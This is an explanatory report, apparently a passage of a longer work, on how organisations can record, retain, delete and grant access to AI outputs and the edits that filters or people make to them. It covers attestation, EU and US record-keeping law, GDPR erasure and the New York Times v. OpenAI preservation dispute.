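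**Secure hardware.** Some processors have an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) uses one for a public agency that wants an AI model to help assess grant applications. Before the model runs, the processor hashes the software, the model, the scoring rules and the prompt template, and signs the result. An outside verifier compares it with a published list of approved versions. The isolated area then signs the model's output together with hashes of the input before releasing the output.

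For the clinic, this would show that a particular model produced "twice a day" from a particular request. But if the dose filter also ran in the isolated area, before the signing, the signature would cover "once a day" and the model's original wording would be lost.

Bicakci's design also pairs two versions of each application. It removes any hidden instructions an applicant planted for the model, keeps hashes of the file before and after cleaning, and adds a report of anything suspicious. A paired record could treat edits to a prompt the same way.

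Outsiders still have to trust the chip maker, its software and whoever maintains the list of approved versions. Bicakci points out that an agency with control over that list has a conflict of interest. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the model computed the output correctly, would remove the need to trust the hardware. Bicakci considers such proofs to still require far too much computation for models with tens of billions of parameters.

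If the clinic runs the same model on the same request and gets "twice a day" again, the stored draft looks more credible. But identical settings may not reproduce the text, because models usually choose words partly at random. Even with the same random choices, the arithmetic can differ slightly between runs.

Computers round their results, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which it rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A server that handles several people's requests together can change the order of its additions depending on what else it is doing. When "once" and "twice" are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which word the model writes, and everything after that word may change too.

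Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, require exact re-runs to use fixed model files, fixed random choices and a server doing nothing else. They found that handling requests in batches prevents an exact match even in modes designed to produce one. For a commercial model that runs on the provider's servers, they offer only statistical evidence from repeated runs.

Re-running the request gives only weak evidence about a single sentence. If the clinic ran it 1,000 times and never got "twice", the true rate would probably be below 0.3%. A rate just under that could still produce thousands of wrong doses in a million replies. The clinic also can't re-run the request once the provider withdraws the model.

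The provider's signature is probably enough for a dispute between the clinic and the provider, because it stops the provider from disowning the text. A patient who suspects both of them has more reason to want secure hardware. Running the model again is mainly useful when nobody arranged for a signature or secure hardware in advance.

### What existing proposals store

Several recent designs for AI records contain parts of a paired record, but they differ in whether they keep the words themselves.

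| Proposal | Original text | Displayed text | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues (prototype) | Hash, with an optional short preview | No separate field | Approvals and changes of settings, not edits to a text |
| AuditWeave | Possible | Possible | Possible as linked events |
| Sharif | Hash only | Hash only | Human override, with the reason and original action |
| Verifiable Agent Conversation Records | One version of each message | No separate field | Authorship of lines in code files |
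| VCT | No separate field | Yes | Rewritten prompts and regenerated replies |
| AEX | Signed hash | Delivered with a signed hash | Signed receipt for each change |

The Brown framework mainly records events in the life of an AI system, such as who approved a model and when somebody changed its settings. Its prototype can log hashes of requests and replies, and the full texts can stay in other systems with tighter access controls. Hashes alone aren't quite enough for the NoteAssist investigation, because the hospital could use them to tell that the draft and the signed note differed, but not whether the doctor had changed one comma or the whole plan.

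*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small software library for tracing a conclusion back to its evidence. The library records six kinds of event: a source, a retrieval, a transformation, a model's output, a decision and a person's sign-off. The clinic could record the draft as a model's output, the filter's edit as a transformation and the nurse's approval as a sign-off, and store both the draft and the edited text in the events. The links between events would then lead from the final text back to the draft. However, the library doesn't require users to store the texts, and it lets them store a source's hash instead of its contents. The clinic would still need an outside witness, since AuditWeave relies on a hash chain alone.

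Sharif's draft comes closest to describing the nurse's edit. Its optional field for a human override contains the person's identifier, the reason and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. But the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, so when that action is a sentence, the field can presumably hold only its hash. Software may keep the words in a separate system linked by record number, much as the clinic keeps its texts apart from its commitments.

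*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), by contrast, provides for the full text of messages, tool results and, where available, the model's reasoning. Its format names the model and signs the whole record. It can also label lines in a code file as human, AI, mixed or unknown. However, a message has only one content field, so a developer who wanted to keep both "twice" and "once" would have to add another, which the format allows.

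Neither internet draft is a standard. The official page for the March version of Sharif's draft lists it as an individual submission, and such drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them.

*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for chat histories, which can branch. When a user asks for a new reply or rewrites an earlier question, the system starts a new branch and keeps the old one. The user and the company both sign a single hash that covers all the user's conversations, so neither can later swap in a different version without the other. If the user deletes a conversation, a marker replaces it and preserves cryptographic evidence of what was there. The user can also share part of a conversation with both signatures on it.

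Joint signatures would serve the same purpose as signed receipts for replies that Character.AI's users reworded, provided the app treated each rewording as a new branch. Joint signatures wouldn't show what a filter did before the reply reached the user, because VCT pairs each question with the reply the user received.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) focuses on independent storage. In its design, the company running the agent signs each record and a separate custodian keeps the log. That custodian could serve as the witness that AuditWeave lacks.

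*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes the strongest argument for binding the full texts. It holds that tamper evidence is meaningful because the record covers the whole account of a decision and not a summary. If a log entry read only "filter changed dose", it could be intact and a reader still couldn't tell whether the filter had helped or harmed the patient. The clinic could keep the full account by combining AEX's receipts, which connect the versions, with a protected store of the texts.

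### Storage

A second copy of the text takes little space. If a service produces a million replies a day and each takes 4 kB, the extra copies come to 4 GB a day, or about 1.5 TB a year. That fits on one ordinary hard drive without compression, not counting backups. Each further version of every reply adds the same amount.

The commitments need far less storage. If each reply has three versions, and each version needs a 32-byte commitment and a 32-byte random value, a million replies a day add about 70 GB a year. Xing and colleagues measured a similarly small overhead of 0.9% for a conversation with 21 KB of text.

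The clinic could save more space by storing only the difference between versions, such as "replace 'twice' with 'once'". But if it then lost the displayed text, it would also lose the original, and storing the difference saves no space when a filter replaces the whole reply with a refusal.

Hidden reasoning takes much more storage than replies. At about four bytes per token, 20,000 tokens of reasoning per reply would add 80 kB, or about 29 TB a year for the same million replies a day.

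## What must be kept, for how long, and when must it be deleted?

Storage is cheap, so the limits on keeping two versions of an AI text are mostly legal, and laws differ in what they count as a record. A clinic can log events, such as "09:14:03, dose filter changed a reply". It can keep the text, which usually means the final instruction, "Take 20 mg once a day." Or it can keep both versions, the original with "twice a day" and the edited one with "once a day". These options preserve different evidence, though people often treat them as a single duty to keep records. A clinic that logs only events can show that its filter acted, but not whether the filter was right. If it keeps only the final text, it can't show that anything changed.

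### Events under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and some police work. Annex I covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks, including many medical devices. The clinic's software could fall under Annex I if it counts as a medical device, but an ordinary chatbot falls under neither annex.

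*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks or major modifications, and events that help the provider and the deployer to monitor the system. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Lawmakers postponed it to these dates in 2026.

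The article doesn't define "events", so it is unclear whether the word includes what a model wrote before a filter changed it. The article's only detailed list suggests it doesn't, because the list doesn't mention the wording of any output. That list applies to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, and requires a record of the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

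A provider could probably comply with Article 12 by logging each edit with its time and the rule behind it. But keeping the original output would better serve the log's purposes, because an entry that reads "filter acted" can't show whether the model is dangerous or the filter is faulty. A regulator could reasonably ask a provider whose filter changes doses how it identifies risks without the original text. No court has decided whether the original must be kept, because the duty doesn't apply yet.

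The Act requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. The provider's duty, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, covers only logs under the provider's control and requires a period that suits the system's purpose. Deployers have a similar duty under Article 26(6), according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*. If the filter runs on the provider's servers, the clinic could keep its own logs for six months and still have no entry for the change from "twice" to "once".

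Six months is also a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a lawsuit. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI eight months after her son's death. A company that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the last of his before she filed, unless it had already expected a lawsuit.

Technical standards may eventually define "events" more precisely. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, reached its final draft in spring 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*). A European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had reached the stage where national bodies comment, and neither was final in June. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes the international standard as covering the "logging of events", the same word the Act uses. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition. If that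 date holds, providers of Annex III systems will have less than six months to adapt their logs before the duty begins.

### Originals under the US securities rule

American stockbrokers work under a stricter rule, 17a-4, from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They must keep copies of sent business messages for three years, and some other records for six. Until the SEC amended the rule in 2022, a firm that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Firms can now keep an audit trail instead. The trail must include every modification and deletion, with the date, the time and, where applicable, the person responsible. It must also contain enough information to recreate the original record.

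Suppose a broker's AI assistant drafts an email that reads "This fund can't lose money," and a filter changes it to "This fund carries risk" before it goes out. The firm has to keep the email it sent. If an employee later rewrites the stored copy, the audit trail must let an SEC examiner recover the sent version. But the draft was never sent, so the rule doesn't clearly require the firm to keep it.

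The answer changes if the assistant emails its draft to a supervisor for approval. The rule also covers internal messages about the firm's business, so the draft becomes a separate record. As with a doctor's signature, the duty to keep a text depends on when it becomes a record, and a filter that acts within a second of the model finishing will usually act before then.

| Law | Log of changes | Final text | Both versions |
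|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, as events | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| SEC rule 17a-4, audit-trail option | Yes | Yes | Yes, for changes to a required record |
| FDA rule, 21 CFR 11.10(e) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for changes to a required record |
| Medicare manual | Date and author of each change | Yes, to support a claim | Yes, for amended records |
| HIPAA amendment rule | No | Not under this rule | No |
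| California Penal Code 13663 | Partly | Yes | First AI draft and final report |

Of the laws in the table, only California's police law clearly covers AI text before someone adopts it as a record. Under the others, the clinic could discard "twice a day" if the filter changed it before the instruction entered the patient's file.

### The duty to delete

European data protection law, by contrast, limits retention. Under Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and may keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, so the clinic has to choose a period and be able to justify it. It can't justify keeping data just because it might want it one day.

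A patient can also ask the clinic to erase her data under Article 17. The clinic can refuse to the extent that it needs the data to comply with a legal duty or to bring or defend legal claims. Other exceptions include public health and some research. If she disputes a fact in the data, or needs the data for a claim of her own, she can instead ask for restriction, which means the clinic keeps the data but largely stops using it.

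The exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU law or the law of a member state. An order from an American court doesn't qualify, but a company facing one could argue that it needs the data for its legal defence.

The retention rules in the GDPR and the AI Act also depend on each other. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse erasure when EU law requires it to keep data, and the AI Act requires it to keep logs for six months unless data protection law provides otherwise. A provider can avoid most of this circularity by keeping names and message text out of the log. It can then keep an entry with a time, a filter version and the category "name masked" for six months, and delete the name itself much sooner.

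Deleting the text may still leave a hash of it in a tamper-evident log. European regulators generally treat a hash of personal data as pseudonymised, which means the name is gone but somebody could still connect the data to a person, so it normally remains personal data. In a 2019 joint paper, Spain's data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor accepted that a hash might count as anonymous, but only if the organisation can show that the risk of re-identification is low enough.

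In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepted that a commitment no longer threatens anyone's confidentiality once an organisation deletes the original text and the secret random value. It described this as close to erasure but didn't declare it equivalent. The question became more dependent on circumstances in September 2025, when the EU's highest court ruled in a case about a bank's shareholders and creditors. It held that pseudonymised data aren't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them, because that depends on whether the holder can reasonably identify the person.

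The clinic therefore has a good argument for keeping a commitment after it destroys the draft and the random value, but a regulator may disagree. The other fields stored with the commitment may weaken the argument. Even though nobody can open the commitment, someone with the appointment book could use record number 7041, the time and the nurse's staff number to identify the patient.

### The danger of storing what a filter removed

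Storing originals can undo the protection a filter was meant to provide. Suppose the clinic masks names and diagnoses in 100,000 messages and keeps every original beside its masked copy. A thief who stole both versions could find the hidden names and diagnoses by comparing them, which would be easier than searching ordinary messages for anything sensitive.

A provider that keeps raw output also keeps any dangerous text in it. If a filter blocks a model's instructions for making a poison, the customer sees a refusal, but the provider still has the instructions on file. After a year it may have thousands of such texts, sorted by topic. Safety staff need some of them to find out why the model wrote them and whether the filter catches similar cases, but they don't need every copy, and hardly anyone else in the company needs any.

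Encryption helps if the provider stores the keys separately from the texts, but an employee with access to both can still read everything. Deletion is more reliable because nobody can steal a deleted text. A provider could keep a small sample of blocked texts for its safety team, delete the rest within days, and keep the category and commitment of each in its log. Once a reply is deleted, the provider can't prove that the filter was right to block it. For a poison recipe, deletion is usually still the better choice, unless the user has already been hurt or somebody has reported a crime.

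### The New York Times and the deleted chats

The longest dispute over keeping AI text began on 27 December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The Times accuses OpenAI of copying its articles to train models and of letting ChatGPT reproduce them for users, which the parties call regurgitation. The second accusation made users' conversations evidence. Other publishers later filed their own lawsuits.

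OpenAI normally keeps a conversation until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days. Temporary Chats disappear from the user's screen once closed, and OpenAI removes them within 30 days too. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop these deletions. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

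By May, OpenAI had still not committed to doing this voluntarily. In an *Order* of 13 May, Wang (2025) directed it to preserve and separate all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users or privacy laws required it to delete.

Wang (2025) declined to reconsider in a second *Order* three days later. OpenAI had argued that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. She replied that a user might get Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hear about the lawsuit and delete the chats. If many users did that, the surviving chats would be misleading.

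To see how much this could matter, suppose users keep 90 million chats, of which 900 contain an article, and delete 10 million, of which 1,000 contain one. A sample of the surviving chats would give a rate of 1 in 100,000. The rate across all 100 million is 1.9 in 100,000, almost twice as high, even though users deleted only a tenth of their chats.

OpenAI (2025) objected in June that the publishers had no evidence that users behaved this way. It also argued that compliance would take months of engineering and require it to store chats about people's budgets, relationships and illnesses indefinitely. The theory was speculative, as OpenAI said, but the best way to test it was to examine some deleted chats, which was impossible if OpenAI kept destroying them. A temporary order covering a random sample of deletions would have tested the theory with much less intrusion. Wang had invited the parties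 to propose ways of checking whether the deleted chats differed, and she later ordered a sampling exercise. Its results are redacted in the public version of the publishers' filing.

The order required OpenAI to keep chats it had promised users it would delete. In June 2025, a person who deleted a chat about an illness would no longer see it, but OpenAI would still have it. Lightcap (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as developers who used OpenAI's models without a special agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. The Enterprise and Edu versions were exempt. A hospital with an exempt contract could therefore still have its chats deleted, but a patient using the free version could not. OpenAI kept the affected chats in a separate system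 that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, left the duty in place that June, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025). The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended the general duty by agreement as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving chats from accounts linked to a list of web domains, mostly news sites, wherever the users were.

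So OpenAI probably erased the chats that Europeans deleted that summer, though late, and it may still have the ones that Americans deleted. In its October update, OpenAI said it was still storing the data from April to September 2025. The agreement doesn't explain why it exempts Europe, but a likely reason is that the GDPR's exception for legal duties is narrow.

### Twenty million conversations

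Keeping the chats didn't give the publishers access to them. They had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and accepted 20 million, the number OpenAI had proposed. OpenAI then offered only the conversations that a search linked to the publishers' work. OpenAI said in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that the publishers had conceded that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the sample might support their claim. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations.

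Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November 2025 to hand over the whole sample. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that she considered the unrelated chats relevant too, because they could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. Anyone supporting or disputing a claim that regurgitation is rare needs to compare the number of chats that contain it with the total. She found that three things protected users well enough: the small size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting the publishers' use of the data. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, as the ABA Journal reports in *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

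OpenAI had delivered the sample in December with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, about 950 for each of the 20 million conversations. Wang called the data "unusable" at a hearing on 15 January, and a week later OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions. It could do so only because it still had the unredacted text, which is a good argument for keeping originals when software does the redacting.

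In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, and to work out with the publishers how to remove identifying details. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block regurgitation. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes Wang's finding that OpenAI's witness was badly prepared for his deposition.

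The date matters because a filter changes what can be proved from a log. Conversations from after the filter was introduced may show few copied articles because the model stopped producing them, or because the filter stopped users from seeing them. Nobody can tell which from the displayed output. The 2025 preservation order wouldn't have helped, since it covered the logs OpenAI already made and didn't require the company to start recording unfiltered output.

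### The request for sanctions

On 9 July 2026, the publishers filed a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and compressed tens of billions more so that nobody could search them. They also allege that it kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order. By their account, OpenAI had to replace over a million conversations in the sample of 20 million because it had deleted them, and another 731,402 because of a processing error.

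The publishers' most serious allegation is that OpenAI could search its logs all along. In a sworn statement in May 2025, OpenAI engineer Vincent Monaco said the company had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers say he contradicted this when they questioned him again in April 2026, and that OpenAI already had a searchable set of 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. Much of his testimony is blacked out, so outsiders can't judge how fully it contradicts his earlier statement.

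The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million sample and to find that the logs would have shown substantial copying. They also want jurors to hear about the deletions. OpenAI has indicated that it can't restore the deleted data, according to the Daily Herald. In August, OpenAI accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI also alleges in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the Times deleted evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models.

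Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act when a party loses electronic evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit, because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the evidence can't be replaced. The court may do what is needed to repair the harm, but it may tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavourable only if it finds that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. Deleting a chat because a user asked is weak evidence of that intent. Continuing to delete chats after a judge has ordered the company to stop would be much stronger evidence, and a separate part of Rule 37 lets courts punish disobedience without finding that intent.

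There appears to be no public ruling on the motion yet. In November, the publishers were also still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide major issues without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

A better event log might have narrowed the fight over deletion. If a company records each time its copyright filter acts, a court can order it to save those conversations and a random sample of the rest, and let it delete everything else. The order would miss some copied articles that the filter didn't catch, but the sample would show roughly how many. Without such records, a judge may have to order the company to keep billions of chats in order to protect a few hundred relevant ones.

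### A retention schedule for three kinds of edit

A clinic or chatbot company can't sensibly keep every original for the same length of time, because the harm from losing a text and the harm from keeping it both depend on what the edit changed. The periods below are judgments rather than legal requirements, and a stricter local law would override them.

| Edit | Original text | Log entry without the text | If the person asks for deletion |
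|---|---|---|---|
| Masked personal data | 30 days | One year | Delete the original |
| Corrected fact in a consequential document | As long as the document, or until the time limit for claims if later | The same | Restrict access while a legal duty or likely claim remains |
| Change of tone in casual chat | 7 days | 7 days, then only daily totals | Delete both versions |

The clinic should delete masked personal data early, because the filter removed it to protect someone. It still needs the data briefly in case the filter made a mistake. If the filter turns a drug called "Jasmine" into {NAME}, for example, a patient may ring to ask what she is supposed to take. Thirty days gives her time to complain and staff time to check a sample, and some hospitals delete AI scribe recordings after the same period. The clinic should then destroy the masked text and its random value. It can keep the log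 entry for a year, which is longer than the AI Act's minimum and would have covered the eight months before Garcia sued.

When an edit corrects a fact, both versions should be kept much longer, because the harm may appear late and the exact words matter. If the clinic keeps its patient instructions for eight years, it should keep "twice a day" and "once a day" for eight years too. A patient who has a stroke in year three can then find out whether the filter corrected the model's answer or made it wrong. The period may have to be longer for a child, since in many places the time limit for suing starts only when the child becomes an adult. Data minimisation still applies, so the clinic should keep the changed sentence, the prescription and the details of the edit, but not the whole conversation.

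AI scribe drafts that a doctor corrects before signing don't need to be kept this long, and keeping a random sample is usually enough. The doctor knows what the patient said and vouches for the correction, whereas the filter has access only to the prescription file.

When an edit changes only the tone, the original should be kept for the shortest period. If a filter turns "That's a silly idea" into "That may not work," the original is hardly ever useful, and keeping it means storing large amounts of private conversation. A week is long enough for engineers to notice that an update has made the filter change too much. However, the software may misclassify a change of meaning as a change of tone. For example, changing "Don't take these together" to "You may prefer not to take these together" weakens a warning. When the classification is uncertain, the software should treat the edit as a corrected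 fact.

A user's own rewording of a chatbot's reply doesn't fit any of these rows. The company should keep the model's version for as long as it keeps the conversation, and delete them together. This is because the company and the user may later disagree about who wrote what, as Garcia and Character.AI may have.

Different retention periods are hard to apply in a single tamper-evident log because removing one entry breaks the chain. The clinic can keep a separate log for each kind of edit and start a new one every month. When the last entry in a monthly log expires, the clinic deletes the whole log and keeps only the root hash that its witness already has. That hash covers so many entries that it reveals nothing about any patient.

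A legal hold suspends the deletion schedule only for the records the dispute concerns. If a patient's family threatens to sue, the clinic should stop deleting her instructions, their originals and the filter's records for that drug, and let everyone else's expire as usual. It should log who started the hold, what it covers and when it ends. It should also create a test record due for deletion the next day, place it under the hold, and check two days later that it still exists. When the hold ends, the clinic should delete any held records whose normal retention period has run out.

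## Who should be able to see which version?

A clinic that keeps "twice a day" on file for eight years will have to decide who may read it. The patient, the nurse or the company that supplied the model might ask to see it, and later perhaps an inspector or a lawyer. They don't all need the same information. The patient may only want to know whether anyone changed her instructions, while her lawyer needs the exact words and some assurance that the clinic didn't write them afterwards.

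### Four levels of access

With notice, a patient learns that someone or something edited the text. An explanation also gives the kind of edit and the reason for it, such as "a filter changed the dose to match your prescription". Access to the original lets her read the AI's wording, "Take 20 mg twice a day." Verification lets her check that this is the text the clinic logged at the time, using something the clinic doesn't control.

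People can check that an original hasn't been changed without seeing it. The clinic's patient holds a receipt with a commitment to the draft, so the clinic can't later produce a different draft without her finding out, even though she has never read the real one. An auditor can check a whole log from its hashes without opening any messages. Sometimes a company instead hands over an original, but the recipient has nothing to check it against.

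### What patients and customers can already demand

Section 164.524 of the HIPAA privacy rule, *Access of individuals to protected health information* (Department of Health and Human Services, 2020 edition), gives an American patient the right to inspect and copy what a clinic keeps about her in its designated record set. If only engineers read the log of filter edits, the log is probably outside that set, and she could get the final instruction but not the original wording, "twice a day". If a doctor opens the log to work out whether she has been taking too much, the doctor is using it to decide her care, and the clinic has a much weaker reason to refuse her a copy.

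Once a text is in the record set, the clinic can withhold it only on listed grounds. For some of these, the patient has no right to have the refusal reviewed. They include psychotherapy notes, material compiled for a legal case, and information that someone other than a health care provider gave under a promise of confidentiality, if access would probably reveal the source. A log that software writes every day isn't really compiled for a legal case, but a report on the log that the clinic's lawyers order after a complaint would be.

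The clinic can also refuse if a licensed health professional judges that access is reasonably likely to endanger someone's life or physical safety, but not just because it would upset the patient. A related ground covers text that mentions another person, if access is reasonably likely to cause that person substantial harm, unless that person is a health care provider. The clinic therefore couldn't use it to spare the nurse embarrassment. The patient can have a refusal on either ground reviewed by a second professional who took no part in the decision. The clinic must explain the refusal in plain language and, as far as possible, give her the rest of what she asked for.

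Under the rule, a clinic may give a patient a summary in place of her record only if she agrees in advance to both the summary and any fee. AI companies that replace a model's reasoning with a summary don't offer their customers that choice. The 2026 HHS rule that Pennic reported on shortens the deadline for giving patients copies, so a clinic should check the other details against the revised text.

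In Europe, the right of access under the GDPR covers personal data whether or not anyone uses it to make decisions. In *Pankki S* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided how much a person may learn about what staff did with their data. J.M., an employee and customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S, learned in 2014 that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times in late 2013. The bank later dismissed him, and in May 2018 he asked who had looked, exactly when, and why.

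The bank explained that someone with his surname owed money to a customer he advised, and that it had wanted to rule out a conflict of interest. It refused to name the employees, and the Finnish data protection office rejected his request for an order against the bank.

The court held that J.M. had a right to the dates and purposes of the consultations. He could have the names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and even then the employees' rights would count. J.M. doubted the reason the bank gave, but he didn't argue that the staff had acted without its authorization. For a doubt like that, the court pointed to the data protection authority, which can demand the information itself. J.M. had already gone to his authority, and this fallback, though sensible, works only if the authority is willing to investigate.

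The judgment concerned people who looked at data, but the GDPR's definition of processing also includes altering data. The clinic's patient could therefore argue that she has a right to learn when and why the filter and the nurse changed text about her. The nurse's name would usually stay private.

She may also have a right to the original. The court repeated that a copy must reproduce personal data "fully and faithfully" and that a general description isn't enough. If the clinic still stores "twice a day" in a file linked to her, that is information about her, even though it is wrong. The case didn't involve AI drafts. Trade secrets and other people's rights can limit what she gets, but the court added that they shouldn't lead to a refusal of all information.

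The EU's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation, but the relevant article doesn't mention a right to see the AI output. The European Commission's *Article 86*, which reproduces the Act's current text, applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on a system's output and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Someone whose bank refused her a loan could ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right probably doesn't apply to the clinic's patient if the software counts as a medical device, because medical devices fall under Annex I.

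### What inspectors can open

Article 21 of the EU AI Act will require a provider of a high-risk system to give a competent authority access to the system's automatic logs if the authority makes a reasoned request. The duty covers only logs under the provider's control and starts on the same dates as the logging duty. Even with full access, an inspector may find only an entry such as "filter acted", without the original output.

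The European Commission's *Article 74* gives authorities access in steps. They get full access to a provider's documentation and to the data it used for training and testing, where they need it for their work. They get source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies, and only after they have exhausted tests and checks based on the other material or found them insufficient. A similar order would suit original outputs. An inspector could start with the list of edits and open the texts if the list doesn't answer the inspector's question.

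Amendments the European Union adopted in 2026 give stronger powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The office now has sole charge of most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its model, but not of medical devices. Its officials can enter premises in the EU, copy records and ask staff to explain them, and the office can appoint independent experts to help. A company that refuses an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

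The AI Office can also order a company to keep all the data and documents the office considers necessary to assess compliance. Such an order could cover raw outputs that no logging rule required the company to keep, much as a legal hold does in a lawsuit. But the office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so an injured user can't count on the office to pass evidence to her lawyer.

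Since the 2026 amendments to Article 77 of the EU AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider or deployer for them if necessary. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether a system discriminates, the equality authority can ask for a technical test of the system.

### What courts and defendants can get

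The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, will soon give injured Europeans a more direct route to the evidence. It treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May from 9 December). Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable rule on disclosure.

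If the filter wrongly changed a correct dose and the patient fell ill, she could sue the company that supplied the filter. She could also sue the clinic if it had built the filter itself, because the directive counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could matter a great deal if the evidence is a file of hashes and record numbers.

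If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the defendant can try to prove otherwise. The patient must still prove that she was harmed. Once she has established the defect, the court also presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm.

The directive helps the patient less if the defendant has deleted the original. A defendant has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, and it is unclear whether a court would presume a defect because a company had deleted a draft on schedule. The patient might rely on another presumption, for claimants who face excessive difficulty because a case is technically complex, but she would have to show that a defect was likely. The patient must also disclose evidence if the defendant shows a need for it. The disclosure duty doesn't apply to anyone outside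 the lawsuit, so if she sues only the filter's supplier, this part of the directive doesn't give her the nurse's edits in the clinic's system.

Under the directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose a trade secret after weighing the need to protect it, and can then order measures to keep it confidential. One common measure lets lawyers read a document that their client can't see. That protects the company, but it can be cruel, as when Megan Garcia's lawyers could read her son's last messages and she could not.

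In Brady v. Maryland (1963), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment. In Kyles v. Whitley (1995), it held that prosecutors must also find out about favourable evidence known to the police. Suppose an AI draft of a police report says "he kept his hands visible" and the officer deletes the sentence. If the case depends on whether the defendant threatened the officer, the prosecutor may have to give the draft to the defence.

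This duty is weaker for AI drafts because prosecutors decide what is favourable, and a prosecutor who has only the final report has no reason to suspect that the draft differs. The duty also helps little if the draft is gone. In Arizona v. Youngblood (1988), the Supreme Court held that police who fail to preserve potentially useful evidence violate due process only if they acted in bad faith. A department that never switched on draft retention could probably answer a claim of bad faith by saying that it used the software's default setting. California requires the first draft to be kept, which the constitutional rule generally doesn't.

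### The arguments for wide and narrow access

People can't contest a decision if they don't know what went into it. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, makes this argument about decisions on credit, insurance, jobs and housing. Someone who favours narrow access can answer that an explanation is often enough. If the clinic tells the patient that a filter changed her dose to match her prescription, she can check the dose against the prescription herself. But that works only if the explanation is true, and J.M. complained that he didn't believe the one he had.

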